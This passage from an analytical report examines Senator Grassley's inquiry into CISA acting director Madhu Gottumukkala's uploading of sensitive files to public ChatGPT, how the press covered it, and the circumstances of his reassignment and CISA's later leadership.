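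Gottumukkala could have explained his own reasons briefly, but establishing the basis for the approval requires documents. A dated request naming the approver would largely settle whether he "forced CISA's hand", as one official claimed. Grassley defined "records" to include emails, calendar entries, meeting minutes and drafts, which would help if the approval was informal.

In his third question, Grassley asked what the "short-term and limited" scope of Gottumukkala's ChatGPT use was meant to be and what it turned out to be. He slightly changed CISA's meaning by writing that Gottumukkala's access "was supposed to be" short-term and limited. Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* quoted McCarthy as saying, "This use was short-term and limited." McCarthy was describing what Gottumukkala had done, and she did not say that anyone had set a limit beforehand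 that he could have exceeded.

An answer to the fourth question would have cleared this up, since Grassley asked whether anyone had given Gottumukkala guidance on the scope of his use and requested copies. Written guidance might also have shown what McCarthy meant by "DHS controls". An answer that no written guidance existed would have been damaging, because it would mean that CISA had let its acting director use a consumer chatbot without written limits.

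The public knows little about the scope of Gottumukkala's ChatGPT use beyond CISA's statement that he last used it in mid-July. Grassley requested "all records" on the scope, which seem to include the sensor logs.

The two most important requests in Grassley's letter were for a list and copies of everything Gottumukkala had uploaded, and for an unredacted copy of the DHS review with its findings. Anyone who could read the files could judge fairly quickly how much their exposure mattered.

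The review would show DHS's own conclusions, if DHS wrote them down. None of the officials who spoke to Politico is on record as having seen a final report. Grassley asked for "the review" here instead of his broader term, "records", so DHS could have read the request narrowly and answered that no such document existed. He also didn't ask whether anyone had been disciplined, though the findings might have covered that.

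Seventh, Grassley asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents and, if not, why not. No public information answers the question. Even if the court order had kept OpenAI from complying, a request would show that someone at CISA or DHS thought the exposure was worth containing.

**Continued use.** Finally, Grassley asked whether Gottumukkala was still using public ChatGPT for government business or planned to. CISA had largely answered the first part a week earlier, in an email quoted by IBTimes UK that said he last used it in mid-July, but only he could describe his plans. The agency provided no records to support the date and did not say whether he could have obtained another exception.

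All eight of Grassley's questions are about Gottumukkala's own conduct and how officials dealt with it. He did not ask how many other CISA employees had exceptions or what the agency had done to prevent a repeat. When he wrote to CISA in June about the GitHub exposure, he did ask for its policies on contractors' use of platforms like GitHub and for the steps it had taken to stop another leak.

### Why a Republican chairman's letter mattered

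Grassley's letter was harder for DHS to dismiss than Thompson's criticism of Gottumukkala and Noem, which it could easily treat as partisan. Grassley belonged to the president's party, had no obvious interest in embarrassing the administration, and asked for evidence before giving an opinion.

Grassley has questioned CISA about its security under both parties, and his ChatGPT letter seems to continue that oversight rather than show Republicans turning against Gottumukkala. In July 2024, when Joe Biden was president, he asked the agency about hackers who had broken into its systems through flaws in software from the company Ivanti. CISA had learned of the intrusion on January 26 of that year. It published a warning about the flaws on February 29 without revealing that it had been a victim, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Grassley wrote that CISA apparently "hasn’t taken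 adequate steps to ensure the safety of its own systems". He followed up in March 2025, after Trump had returned to office.

His other advantage over the House Democrats was that, as a chairman, he was much closer to being able to issue a subpoena, a legal order. A witness who defies one risks being held in contempt of Congress. But his letter was only a request. Grassley wrote "please respond" and named no consequence for missing the deadline. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wanted senators to hold a hearing, called the letter a "formal inquiry" in *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, which is fair as long as "formal" doesn't suggest that CISA had to comply.

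Grassley probably could not have issued a subpoena alone. Senate committee chairs usually need the ranking member's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. The other common route is a committee vote. Neither looks like a serious obstacle here, since the ranking member was a Democrat and House Democrats were already demanding answers from Gottumukkala. There is no public sign that Grassley tried to issue a subpoena.

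As chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Republican Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky could issue subpoenas without Democratic consent, Bloomberg Law's *Jenner & Block attorneys look at subpoena powers, House rules* reported. Paul was already hostile to CISA, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the uploads.

### No public reply

By early December 2026, no answer from CISA, no follow-up letter about ChatGPT and no released records had surfaced. CISA may have replied privately, and Grassley would not have had to publish what he received, particularly if it included documents marked "For Official Use Only."

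The deadline fell during a DHS shutdown, which began when the department's funding lapsed the previous weekend. It was in its fourth day on February 17, according to a news report cited in Grassley's later letter to DHS about the shutdown. CISA had planned to keep well under half its staff working. The shutdown would reasonably explain a late reply, but it doesn't adequately explain why CISA had sent none by December.

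On February 26, one week after the deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to another job. The timing doesn't show that the letter, or a failure to answer it, had anything to do with the move. But the move complicated any reply, because his successor, Nick Andersen, could hand over the agency's records but was in no position to explain why Gottumukkala had wanted ChatGPT. Robert Costello, whose office had received the request for access, was no longer CISA's chief information officer either. DHS had reassigned him hours before Gottumukkala, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

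Grassley's June letter on the GitHub exposure is the best available clue to what happened. In it, he reminded Andersen that he had written in February about "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information. He did not say whether CISA had answered, and he did not repeat his questions. His cautious wording would be a little odd if CISA had already confirmed the uploads to him, though he may just have been describing what he asked in February.

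Grassley's handling of the Ivanti case suggests that he complains when CISA falls short. The agency's director answered his July 2024 letter, but in a follow-up eight months later, in March 2025, Grassley wrote that CISA "has failed to provide these records, which I requested". Ten months after the ChatGPT letter, he does not seem to have made a similar complaint. CISA may have satisfied him privately, or he may have lost interest once Gottumukkala was gone. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since he had a newer CISA lapse to pursue.

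### What other Republicans said

Grassley appears to be the only elected Republican who publicly raised the uploads. CyberScoop's February feature on the state of the agency, *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, named two people on the right who had expressed concern about them: Grassley and Laura Loomer, a conservative activist who holds no office. CyberScoop described Loomer's remarks as "racially tinged".

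Ja'han Jones, an opinion columnist at MS NOW, wrote that many pro-Trump influencers had responded to the report on the ChatGPT uploads by attacking Gottumukkala's Indian American heritage, according to Raw Story's *Trump's cybersecurity chief under fire from MAGA for 'unmistakably racist reasons'*. This is a columnist's impression of social media and isn't evidence of how Republicans in Congress saw the matter.

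Several of them did have complaints about CISA, but on other subjects. At the January 21 hearing, six days before Politico's article made the uploads public, Andrew Garbarino asked Gottumukkala what reorganization he was planning. Gottumukkala said there was none and promised to tell Congress if that changed, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2026), the Republican majority's summary of the hearing. Tony Gonzales of Texas asked how CISA would protect the midterm elections. Dale Strong of Alabama got an assurance that it had stopped monitoring Americans' lawful speech, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

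The reorganization was still the main Republican grievance in February, after the ChatGPT story had broken. CyberScoop reported that Garbarino and Mark Amodei had been trying without success to get CISA's plans. Garbarino told CyberScoop he did not think Gottumukkala was deliberately lying about the plans and wanted to give him the benefit of the doubt as "the technical guy that has been given a non-technical job to do". A former national security official from the Trump administration was harsher and told CyberScoop that leaders with "security issues" should be moved elsewhere. CyberScoop presented that remark as a response to the polygraph story.

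Gottumukkala remained in charge while the confirmation of Sean Plankey, Trump's nominee for permanent director, stalled in 2025. The delay was partly due to another Republican, Senator Rick Scott of Florida, who had objected to Plankey over what the Daily Caller News Foundation called an unrelated contracting dispute. Plankey was still waiting for a Senate vote when Grassley wrote to CISA.

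## How commentators in the US and abroad read the episode

Outside Congress, hardly anyone argued that uploading the files had been acceptable. Commentators disagreed mainly about whether to blame Gottumukkala or the way CISA had handled his access to ChatGPT. Nearly all relied on Politico's article for their facts, and some outlets misreported them.

### Misconduct or bad governance

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen made the harshest judgment, calling the uploads "a fireable offense" and comparing them to a mistake by "an intern on their first day". In the same statement, issued after Grassley's letter, Public Citizen urged senators to hold a public hearing immediately so that Gottumukkala could explain himself.

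Whether the offense was "fireable" depends more on Gottumukkala's fitness for the job than on the law, because DHS could generally remove a political appointee like him without proving that he had broken a rule. A junior employee might only have been retrained, but Branch thought the head of a cybersecurity agency should meet a higher standard. That is reasonable, though a proportionate penalty is hard to determine without knowing what was in the files.

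Branch also blamed "procurement and governance failures, not just individual judgment". Procurement doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Gottumukkala used the public version of ChatGPT and DHS had already built a chatbot for nonpublic material. The case for a governance failure is stronger, because someone approved his exception and no written limits on it have become public.

Public Citizen wrongly claims in its introduction to the statement that Gottumukkala "was authorized to upload" FOUO contracting materials. CISA said only that he had permission to use ChatGPT. The difference matters because if someone had cleared the uploads, that person would share the blame, and firing Gottumukkala alone would look unfair.

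Others put governance first. In *Cybersecurity Chief's AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review*, Breen quoted Chris Hutchins, founder of a data consultancy, as saying that "this is not an AI problem" but one of "governance and workflows". Hutchins thought that a chatbot's informal interface makes people less careful with sensitive information. Irina Raicu, director of the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, blamed a lack of education about AI's privacy and security risks. That is a weak excuse for someone with two decades in information technology, though it may be true of many workers, and federal employees already receive training on sensitive documents.

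Bloomberg Law treated the episode as a case of "shadow AI", which usually means staff using AI tools without their employer's approval. Gottumukkala had an exception that let him use ChatGPT, so the label fits only if his uploads went beyond what that exception allowed.

### The case for a minor lapse

No security specialist appears to have defended Gottumukkala outright or called the uploads harmless. The mildest account was freelance writer Peter Suciu's *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026), published on ClearanceJobs, a site for people who hold security clearances. Suciu referred to Gottumukkala only as a "senior official" who had asked to "experiment with a public AI platform". He concluded that the alerts, audits and internal review had "functioned as designed".

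That is generous to CISA. Such warnings are meant to keep material from leaving federal networks, and there is no public evidence that these warnings did so.

The three experts in the article were more worried than Suciu:

- Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, came closest to Suciu's view. He said that people should treat anything they enter into a public AI tool as non-private, but also that the safeguards had flagged the material and created a chance to improve training.
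- Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at the threat intelligence firm SOCRadar, said that contracting documents can reveal an agency's vendors, prices, internal processes and operational dependencies. He blamed the exception, since CISA had not lacked tools or awareness.
- Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general who is president of the company Forward Edge-AI, said that information in a commercial language model "becomes accessible to all". This is the same overstatement that Mediaite made.

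Coffman argued more convincingly that several unclassified files can together reveal enough to require protection as Secret or higher, and that a chatbot makes it easy to combine them on an unclassified system. It isn't publicly known whether this applied to Gottumukkala's files.

A stronger case for leniency would rest on Gottumukkala's permission to use ChatGPT, the low bar for marking a document "For Official Use Only", and the small chance that another ChatGPT user saw any of the text. It still wouldn't explain why he put marked files into a consumer service.

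### Freestone's argument about approval

Seven months later, Tim Freestone (2026) used the story as a cautionary tale in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*. Writing on September 10, he argued that "approving a tool is not the same as governing every action performed through it". He wrote that the exposure began with an authorized user, an approved exception and an ordinary work task.

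This describes the gap in CISA's defense well, since McCarthy cited only permission to use the tool. An agency could close it by limiting exceptions to public information, or by having software check files for markings before they leave the network.

Freestone then applied the lesson to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence and may have access to contracts or customer records. He wrote that organizations need to know who is accountable for each agent and what authority it exercises. The CISA case is a poor example of that problem because, according to the officials, Gottumukkala uploaded the files himself.

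Freestone also has a commercial interest in the subject. TechRepublic, which published the article, lists him as chief strategy officer at Kiteworks. The company sells products that secure sensitive content sent by email, file transfer and web forms, according to Smart Industry's *Tim Freestone*. It also markets a product called Compliant AI to government agencies and regulated industries, according to SalesTechStar's *Kiteworks Appoints Julia Rasekhi as SVP, Strategic Partnerships & Strategy*. His distinction between a tool and its uses is sound regardless of his employer, but Kiteworks benefits when readers conclude that they need tighter control over files. Seker, Coffman and Hutchins also work for firms that sell security, AI or data services.

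### Coverage outside the US

No foreign government or official appears to have commented publicly on the uploads. Most foreign press coverage summarized Politico's reporting without adding any of its own.

In India, much of the coverage came through the news agency ANI. Deccan Chronicle's *US Cyber Chief Flagged for Uploading Sensitive Files to Public ChatGPT* was an ANI story, and Asianet Newsable's *US cybersecurity chief uploaded sensitive files to public ChatGPT* opened with almost identical sentences, so the number of Indian outlets carrying the story doesn't show that anyone had confirmed it independently. Deccan Chronicle did not mention that Gottumukkala was born in India, but Open Magazine, which also relied on ANI, put his Indian origin in its headline, *Trump's Indian-Origin Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive US Government Files to ChatGPT*.

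Deccan Chronicle's account was detailed but had two odd slips. It called Trump the "former President", though he was a year into his second term. It also reported that six employees went on leave after a polygraph Gottumukkala had requested, but left out that he had reportedly failed it. Without that detail, readers would have had trouble working out which "characterization" he was rejecting when Thompson questioned him.

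News sites for Indian Americans gave his origins more space. The American Bazaar introduced him as "Indian American" and listed his engineering degree from Andhra University. After he lost the post, American Kahani's *Indian American Cybersecurity Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Removed After Tumultuous Tenure* had a section on his background, including his birth in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in 1976. Neither site defended him or treated him as a source of communal pride, and American Kahani reported that some CISA staff were relieved when he left.

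Neither site mentioned hostile comments about his origin. US outlets covered these, including Laura Loomer's remarks and attacks by pro-Trump influencers.

Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, also put Gottumukkala's Indian origin in its headline. Indians are the largest national group in the United Arab Emirates, so this was an obvious angle for its readers. In *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, Lacsina wrote that CISA had granted the exception as part of "an initiative to explore AI tools". That would help explain why he wanted ChatGPT, but McCarthy mentioned no such initiative in published remarks, and Lacsina gave no source for it.

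Pakistani coverage emphasized Trump instead. The Express Tribune's *Trump-appointed cybersecurity chief flagged for sharing internal files on ChatGPT* (2026) did not mention India and was filed under "Pop Culture & Art". The article made one serious mistake. It reported that Gottumukkala himself, rather than DHS, had suspended the six employees after the polygraph. This makes him look as if he punished the people involved in his own failed test.

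British outlets took a similar line to the Pakistani one, as in The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*. Mainstream US coverage focused on his job, his permission to use ChatGPT and the security alerts. Hansen's article opened with the permission, while the left-leaning site Raw Story wrote of a "rookie mistake". The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation summarized Politico's article and CISA's reply fairly neutrally and didn't try to excuse him. Neither Hansen nor the Daily Caller mentioned where he was born.

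### Errors in the retelling

The worst errors tended to be in headlines and summaries, and the articles underneath often contradicted them.

Some coverage wrongly described the files as classified. Da Costa's *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT* called them "classified" in its subheading and key points, but "for official use only" in the article. The headline of *The acting cyber defense director got special permission to use ChatGPT*, on the entertainment site We Got This Covered, put "classified secrets" at the center of a scandal, though the article explained that the files were not classified. The headline of Rude Vulture's *Acting Head of U.S. Cybersecurity Uploaded Confidential Files on Public ChatGPT* is only half wrong, because "confidential" just means private in everyday English, but in the US government it is the lowest level of classified information.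 Mishandling classified information can be a crime, so calling the files classified makes the uploads look much more serious than officials described.

The Daily Caller ran a Daily Caller News Foundation story headlined *US Cyber Defense Agency Head Posted Sensitive Information Online*, which sounds as if anyone could have read the files. TechRepublic's January headline and Global Village Space's *US cybersecurity chief leaked sensitive files to ChatGPT* both used "leaked". That word is defensible for sending material to a company that was not supposed to have it, but many readers will take it to mean deliberate disclosure to the public.

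Da Costa also wrote that Gottumukkala "bypassed" DHSChat, though the article reported that he had asked for permission to use ChatGPT. The IBTimes UK headline had the same flaw.

DHS began its review of the uploads in August 2025, but some outlets made it sound new. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*, based on a TechCrunch summary of Politico's report, said that DHS "is investigating" possible harm. IBTimes UK also used the present tense in its headline, *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala*. CISA would not say whether the review had ended, so it may still have been open in January, but Politico had not reported that it was. The wording could lead readers to think that Politico's article had prompted the review.

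Lacsina quoted CISA as calling Gottumukkala's access "temporary and limited", but McCarthy's statement for the agency had called his use "short-term and limited". Like Grassley's paraphrase, the altered wording suggests a limit set in advance.

### The figure of "at least four" documents

Several articles state that Gottumukkala uploaded at least four documents, but no public evidence supports the number. Freestone linked it to Grassley's letter, in which Grassley gave no number but asked Gottumukkala for a list of everything he had uploaded.

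The figure also appeared on January 29, a week before Grassley's letter, in *CISA Acting Director’s ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026), which attributed it to an internal audit at CISA. American Kahani credited the figure to Politico, but that is probably wrong, because The American Bazaar, Deccan Chronicle and the Daily Caller all followed Politico's article closely, down to the names of the officials at the August meetings, and none gave a number of documents.

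Somebody may have confused the number of documents with the number of Politico's sources. This could easily happen, since Rude Vulture's article has "at least four documents" in its first sentence and "four DHS officials" in its second. But Pandagle and Rude Vulture both mention an audit, which the three close summaries do not. They may have shared another source with information of its own, though neither named one.

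Freestone and American Kahani also both date the uploads to between mid-July and early August 2025. This range seems to combine CISA's date for Gottumukkala's last use of ChatGPT with one official's date for the warnings, so it doesn't show that he was still uploading files in August. American Kahani disclosed that its story was "aggregated by AI from several news reports" before its staff edited it, so the AI may have merged the dates. That would explain why Freestone gave the same range six months later only if he took it from American Kahani or a source they shared.

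## Why Gottumukkala lost the post

DHS moved Gottumukkala out of CISA late on Thursday, February 26, 2026, thirty days after Politico reported the uploads. No official source has named the uploads as the reason, and DHS praised his work.

The publicity about the ChatGPT uploads probably hurt Gottumukkala, but the evidence for that is circumstantial. There is better evidence that he had lost the confidence of people inside the administration, since two officials had reportedly told Noem by November 2025 that he should not be running CISA.

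### The reassignment

Gottumukkala became "director of strategic implementation" at DHS headquarters, and Nick Andersen took over as acting director of CISA. Gottumukkala left the agency altogether, although he had also been its deputy director and the administration could have kept him in that post.

A DHS official told Cybersecurity Dive that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task", taking on a "woke, weaponized, and bloated bureaucracy" and saving taxpayers money on contracts. In his new role he would "continue his work to save taxpayer money", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role*. On Friday a senior DHS official told Axios that the move was "part of Secretary Noem's broader efforts to stop waste, fraud and abuse".

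That is the closest DHS came to giving a reason, but it explains why he got the new job better than why he lost the old one. The praise is weak evidence that Noem was satisfied with him, because departments often compliment officials they are pushing out. India-West's *Madhu Gottumukkala Out As Cybersecurity Chief*, which summarized a later Politico article, noted that the new position had unclear duties and was not listed on the department's website. DHS may have created the job just to give him another position.

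Thompson said on Friday that he looked forward to working with Andersen to "get CISA back on the right track". He repeated his doubts about Gottumukkala's ability to lead, but he mentioned neither ChatGPT nor the polygraph in the published excerpt of his statement.

Andersen had run CISA's cybersecurity division, its largest, since September 2025. Before that he had been chief information officer of the Coast Guard and then of the Navy, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Energy, and Vermont's chief information security officer. Gottumukkala had held no cybersecurity leadership job before CISA.

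Four CISA employees who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive all welcomed the change. One said Gottumukkala "was clearly the wrong person" for the job. Another called Andersen's appointment "the best thing that's happened since this new administration". A US official said Gottumukkala "didn't bring confidence to CISA at a time when CISA needed it". The four employees chose to talk to a reporter and may not be representative of CISA's workforce of more than 2,000, and none of their quoted remarks is about ChatGPT.

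### The conflict with Robert Costello

Robert Costello, CISA's chief information officer, had worked at DHS for 18 years. His office had received Gottumukkala's request for ChatGPT access, and he was one of the officials who met with Gottumukkala about the uploads in August 2025, according to TechRepublic. None of the officials who later described the friction between the two men is on record as attributing it to those meetings.

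On January 15, 2026, Costello learned of a "management-directed reassignment" that gave him about a week to accept a job elsewhere in DHS or resign. TechRepublic's *Acting CISA Director Pushed to Remove Agency CIO* (2026), which retold a Politico report, attributed the story to three anonymous officials. All three said Gottumukkala had directly approved the move. Two said Costello often pushed back on policy, and two cited disagreements over contracts.

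The order lasted about a day. Other political appointees, including Andersen, had not known about it in advance, and one official said they "raised hell". DHS headquarters paused the reassignment and then dropped it before the end of Friday.

CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, would not discuss the case but said that senior personnel decisions were "made at the highest levels" of DHS headquarters and not "independently by one individual". This doesn't contradict the three officials, since Gottumukkala could have sought the transfer and had it approved at headquarters. At the House hearing the following week, he neither confirmed nor denied trying to oust Costello, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Drops Probe Into Officials Over Polygraph Dispute*. CyberScoop's *CISA CIO Robert Costello exits agency* later referred to "conflicting accounts" of whether he had tried. He probably did try, since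 the three officials agree and there was no direct denial.

The failed transfer likely damaged Gottumukkala more than most criticism from Democrats, because it set him against fellow Trump appointees. One of them, Andersen, replaced him six weeks later, although nothing public suggests Andersen was seeking the job.

The dispute may also help explain when the uploads became public. Politico published its story about Costello on January 18 and the one about ChatGPT nine days later. Officials angry about the attempted transfer could have been more willing to talk about the uploads, but this is a guess.

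Costello received transfer orders again in February, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA CIO expected to leave agency after receiving transfer orders* (2026), which cited three people familiar with the matter. One of them said he had several job offers. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that Gottumukkala "finally succeeded" in removing Costello on February 26, hours before Gottumukkala himself was removed. MeriTalk's *Gottumukkala Moves to New DHS Role, Andersen Named Acting CISA Director* cited Cybersecurity Dive's reporting that Costello was reassigned to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Kovacs's *Nick Andersen Appointed Acting Director of CISA* noted that Kevin Diana, CISA's acting chief human capital officer, also had to choose between a new role and resignation.

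Costello stayed at CISA past that Thursday. The following Tuesday, March 3, he announced that it would be his last week there and that he was quitting federal service.

Oddly, DHS removed Gottumukkala on the same day it completed the transfer of Costello that he had wanted. Headquarters may have decided to end the feud by moving both men. The second attempt against Costello may also have finally turned Noem or her advisers against Gottumukkala, though no published account reports this.

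A third possibility is that Costello's transfer had become part of a wider turnover. In early March, FedScoop reported that DHS was replacing its chief information security officer, Hemant Baidwan, and his deputy, Amanda Day. Andersen's behavior fits this explanation fairly well. He had objected to the January transfer, but as acting director he let Costello go and praised his "commitment, integrity, and impact" in a statement published in MeriTalk's *Bob Costello Exiting CISA Amid More CISA Leadership Shakeups*. Or Costello may have preferred one of his other offers by then.

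The quarrel with Costello was separate from the polygraph dispute, although that MeriTalk article also gives the impression that he was among the officials who administered Gottumukkala's test. Politico's *CISA drops probe into failed polygraph test opened by former chief* (2026) does not list him among the seven suspended staff, who include CISA's chief security officer, its deputy chief of staff and two intelligence officials.

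### Staff cuts and contract disputes

CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, in the first year of Trump's second term. Some took buyouts or early retirement, and others were laid off. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026) reported that CISA also sent about 70 people to other DHS offices and received about 30 from them.

CyberScoop described the effects in a feature published the week of the removal. CISA had effectively closed a division that worked with foreign governments, businesses, and state and local authorities. It had cut its election security work and lost senior people in threat hunting, secure software development and efforts against ransomware. A person in industry who used to meet regularly with top CISA officials told CyberScoop they no longer got a response. Complaints came from both parties. One industry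 source said of Gottumukkala, "I don't think anybody would argue he's doing a great job."

Still, the staff losses are a poor explanation for his removal. Trump had resented CISA since it contradicted his false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, and shrinking it was administration policy. The departures had begun before Gottumukkala arrived, and most of CyberScoop's sources blamed the administration and Congress. DHS treated his part in the cuts as an achievement. In a November 2025 memo, he even asked DHS leaders for more hiring to counter Russian and Chinese hackers, according to New India Abroad's *Madhu Gottumukkala reassigned from CISA to DHS director*.

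CyberScoop's article could have added to the pressure on Noem, particularly because Republicans such as Andrew Garbarino were among the critics. But it came out only days before the removal, and DHS may already have decided by then. Gottumukkala told CyberScoop that his critics were a small minority who were "upset that accountability and reform have come to the agency". McCarthy had used almost the same words in January to dismiss the officials who talked about Costello.

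The contract disputes are a more plausible cause. Two days after the removal, Politico published an account of Gottumukkala's tenure based on interviews with nine current and four former cyber officials. Dakota Free Press' *Noem Transfers DSU Grad from DHS Cybersecurity Position Day After Rough Meeting* (2026), a post on a South Dakota political blog, quotes long passages from it. Four current officials said he had cut major contracts, sometimes without considering how much CISA's cyber defense work depended on them or without warning the staff who used them. The officials said he gave little notice before deciding not to renew one of these contracts, a $30 million license for finding vulnerable internet-connected devices across government agencies.

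New India Abroad wrote that he "terminated" this contract, which is stronger than what Politico reported. Letting a license expire is a normal way to save money, and the officials complained mainly about the lack of warning.

DHS praised his contract savings, so it is hard to argue that he lost the post for cutting too much. But Politico reported that the cuts had angered other Trump appointees as well as career staff, which may have left him without allies he needed when other stories appeared.

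Some of the disputes were personal. New India Abroad's summary of the Politico article says that he suspended an employee for two months after a camera recorded them making an obscene gesture at his empty Tesla Cybertruck. He also reassigned his chief of staff after an argument about authority. The officials said that he often lashed out at his staff and that nearly a dozen employees lost their jobs as a result. These stories come from people who disliked working for him, so some may be one-sided, but together with the Costello conflict they suggest that he had few defenders left at CISA.

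### Why Noem waited

In December 2025, after Politico reported the failed polygraph, DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said that Gottumukkala had "the complete and full support of the Secretary". The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Top Goon Blames Staff After Flunking Lie Detector Test* quoted her statement.

Politico later reported, citing three current cybersecurity officials, that two administration officials had told Noem as early as November that Gottumukkala should not be in charge. Two of the three said that she hesitated because she and Corey Lewandowski, a special adviser at DHS and Trump's former campaign manager, feared that removing Gottumukkala would make her look bad. Noem was already under heavy pressure over the department's immigration crackdown.

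The warnings are easier to believe than the motive attributed to Noem, because the officials could have learned of a conversation without knowing what she was thinking. But the motive fits her actions. She had brought Gottumukkala from South Dakota, and DHS kept defending him through three embarrassing Politico stories in about five weeks.

Politico reported why Noem delayed, but not what changed her mind. She may have acted because she was due to testify before the Senate Judiciary Committee on Tuesday, March 3. Grassley, its chairman, had asked CISA for records about the uploads, and his deadline had passed a week before the removal. With Gottumukkala gone, Noem could have told the committee that she had already dealt with the problem.

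This is the best circumstantial link between the uploads and the removal. But Noem could also expect questions about immigration enforcement, and it isn't clear that the uploads would have been one of her main concerns.

Dakota Free Press suggested another trigger, a hostile private meeting on February 25 in which Representative Delia Ramirez told Noem to resign. The blog's only evidence was that Gottumukkala was removed a day later. The accounts it quoted of the meeting were about immigration enforcement and did not mention CISA.

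Moving Gottumukkala didn't protect Noem's own position, if that was her hope. On March 5, Trump announced that Senator Markwayne Mullin would replace her at the end of the month and that she would become a special envoy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Replaces Noem as Homeland Chief After Rocky Tenure* (2026).

### How far the uploads contributed

Senior DHS officials had known about the uploads since August 2025, when two of them reportedly took part in the review. Gottumukkala remained in charge for another six months, so DHS doesn't seem to have considered the uploads alone enough reason to remove him. Congress and the public only found out in January. If the uploads contributed to his removal, they probably did so by embarrassing Noem and the department.

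Politico did not report what reasons the two officials gave when they warned Noem in November. They could have known about the review and mentioned it to her, in which case the uploads may have counted against Gottumukkala before the public heard of them.

News reports of the removal almost always mentioned ChatGPT. Kovacs wrote that the departure came "after reports" of the polygraph and the uploads, and Nextgov/FCW listed those two stories along with the one about Costello. This coverage isn't independent evidence that the uploads led to the removal, because the outlets drew on the same Politico articles and none quoted anyone involved in the decision saying so.

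The polygraph dispute is at least as plausible a cause as the ChatGPT uploads. It had been public a month longer and concerned whether the head of CISA could see intelligence his agency had received. CyberScoop also reported that the ChatGPT story had drawn concern from the right, but that others "were more perturbed by the lie detector story". DHS had defended Gottumukkala on both matters.

The uploads are a possible, even fairly likely, contributing cause, because they gave a senior Republican a specific reason to demand records from CISA. But it would be wrong to write that he lost the post because of ChatGPT. He might well have lost it anyway, given the November warnings and the revolt over Costello, though perhaps not that week.

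### Gottumukkala after CISA

Some online profiles say that Gottumukkala left his new DHS job in March 2026, but no official announcement or news report appears to confirm this. Nextgov/FCW reported at the end of March that he had moved to the strategic implementation role in February, and did not mention him leaving it. Politico's March 28 article reported his removal as CISA's acting director but did not mention a departure from DHS.

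Gottumukkala could plausibly have left around then, since Noem, who had brought him to Washington, was leaving too. But the date is unverified, and he does not appear to have publicly announced another position. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment in March.

There is also no public record of formal discipline. DHS did not describe the reassignment as a punishment, and nobody has reported that he received a reprimand or lost his clearance. In their March letter to two inspectors general, James Walkinshaw and four colleagues said the rules required intelligence officials to review his clearance after the failed polygraph, and asked whether that had happened. The letter does not mention ChatGPT, and no answer to it appears to be public.

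### Plankey, Andersen and LoSapio

When Andersen took over, the administration still wanted Sean Plankey as permanent director. His first nomination had lapsed at the end of 2025, so the administration nominated him again in January. Senators from both parties had blocked him over issues with CISA or the Coast Guard, which he had been advising. In March he told Nextgov/FCW that he had left his Coast Guard role to satisfy a Republican senator. He withdrew in April. His difficulties had no apparent connection to the uploads.

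Andersen kept the job much longer than anyone seems to have planned. In June, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing to hire hundreds of people. By September, it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). But rebuilding was slow, and in November *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) still put the loss under Trump at roughly a third of the workforce.

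Andersen was popular with both parties. Garbarino said he would "gladly support his nomination", and Thompson credited him with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". John Zangardi, a former DHS chief information officer, thought morale had recovered somewhat. Starks (2026) collected these comments on November 2 in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* Thompson's phrase plainly covers Gottumukkala's tenure, but Thompson did not mention ChatGPT.

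By then Andersen was nearing the 210-day limit that federal law generally sets for acting directors. That period would have ended in September if it had started when he took over, so Plankey's withdrawal in April had presumably restarted the clock. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that naming a nominee would stop the clock, but he doubted that anyone at the White House wanted to raise CISA with the president.

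About a week later, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer at the data analytics company Palantir. *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director. If Montgomery was right about the law, the nomination also allowed Andersen to stay on while the Senate considered it. *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (Geller, 2026) said LoSapio could face "steep odds" in the Senate.

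LoSapio appeared before the Senate Homeland Security Committee on November 19. *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reports that he gave only general answers about those three subjects and denied that the US Capitol had been attacked on January 6, 2021. Maggie Hassan, who will chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, was among the senators who questioned him. There is no public sign that she or anyone else asked him about the uploads, although senators can also send nominees written questions.

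In his June letter to Andersen, Grassley briefly mentioned the uploads before turning to the passwords on GitHub. This is the only clear case of someone raising the uploads with any of the three men.

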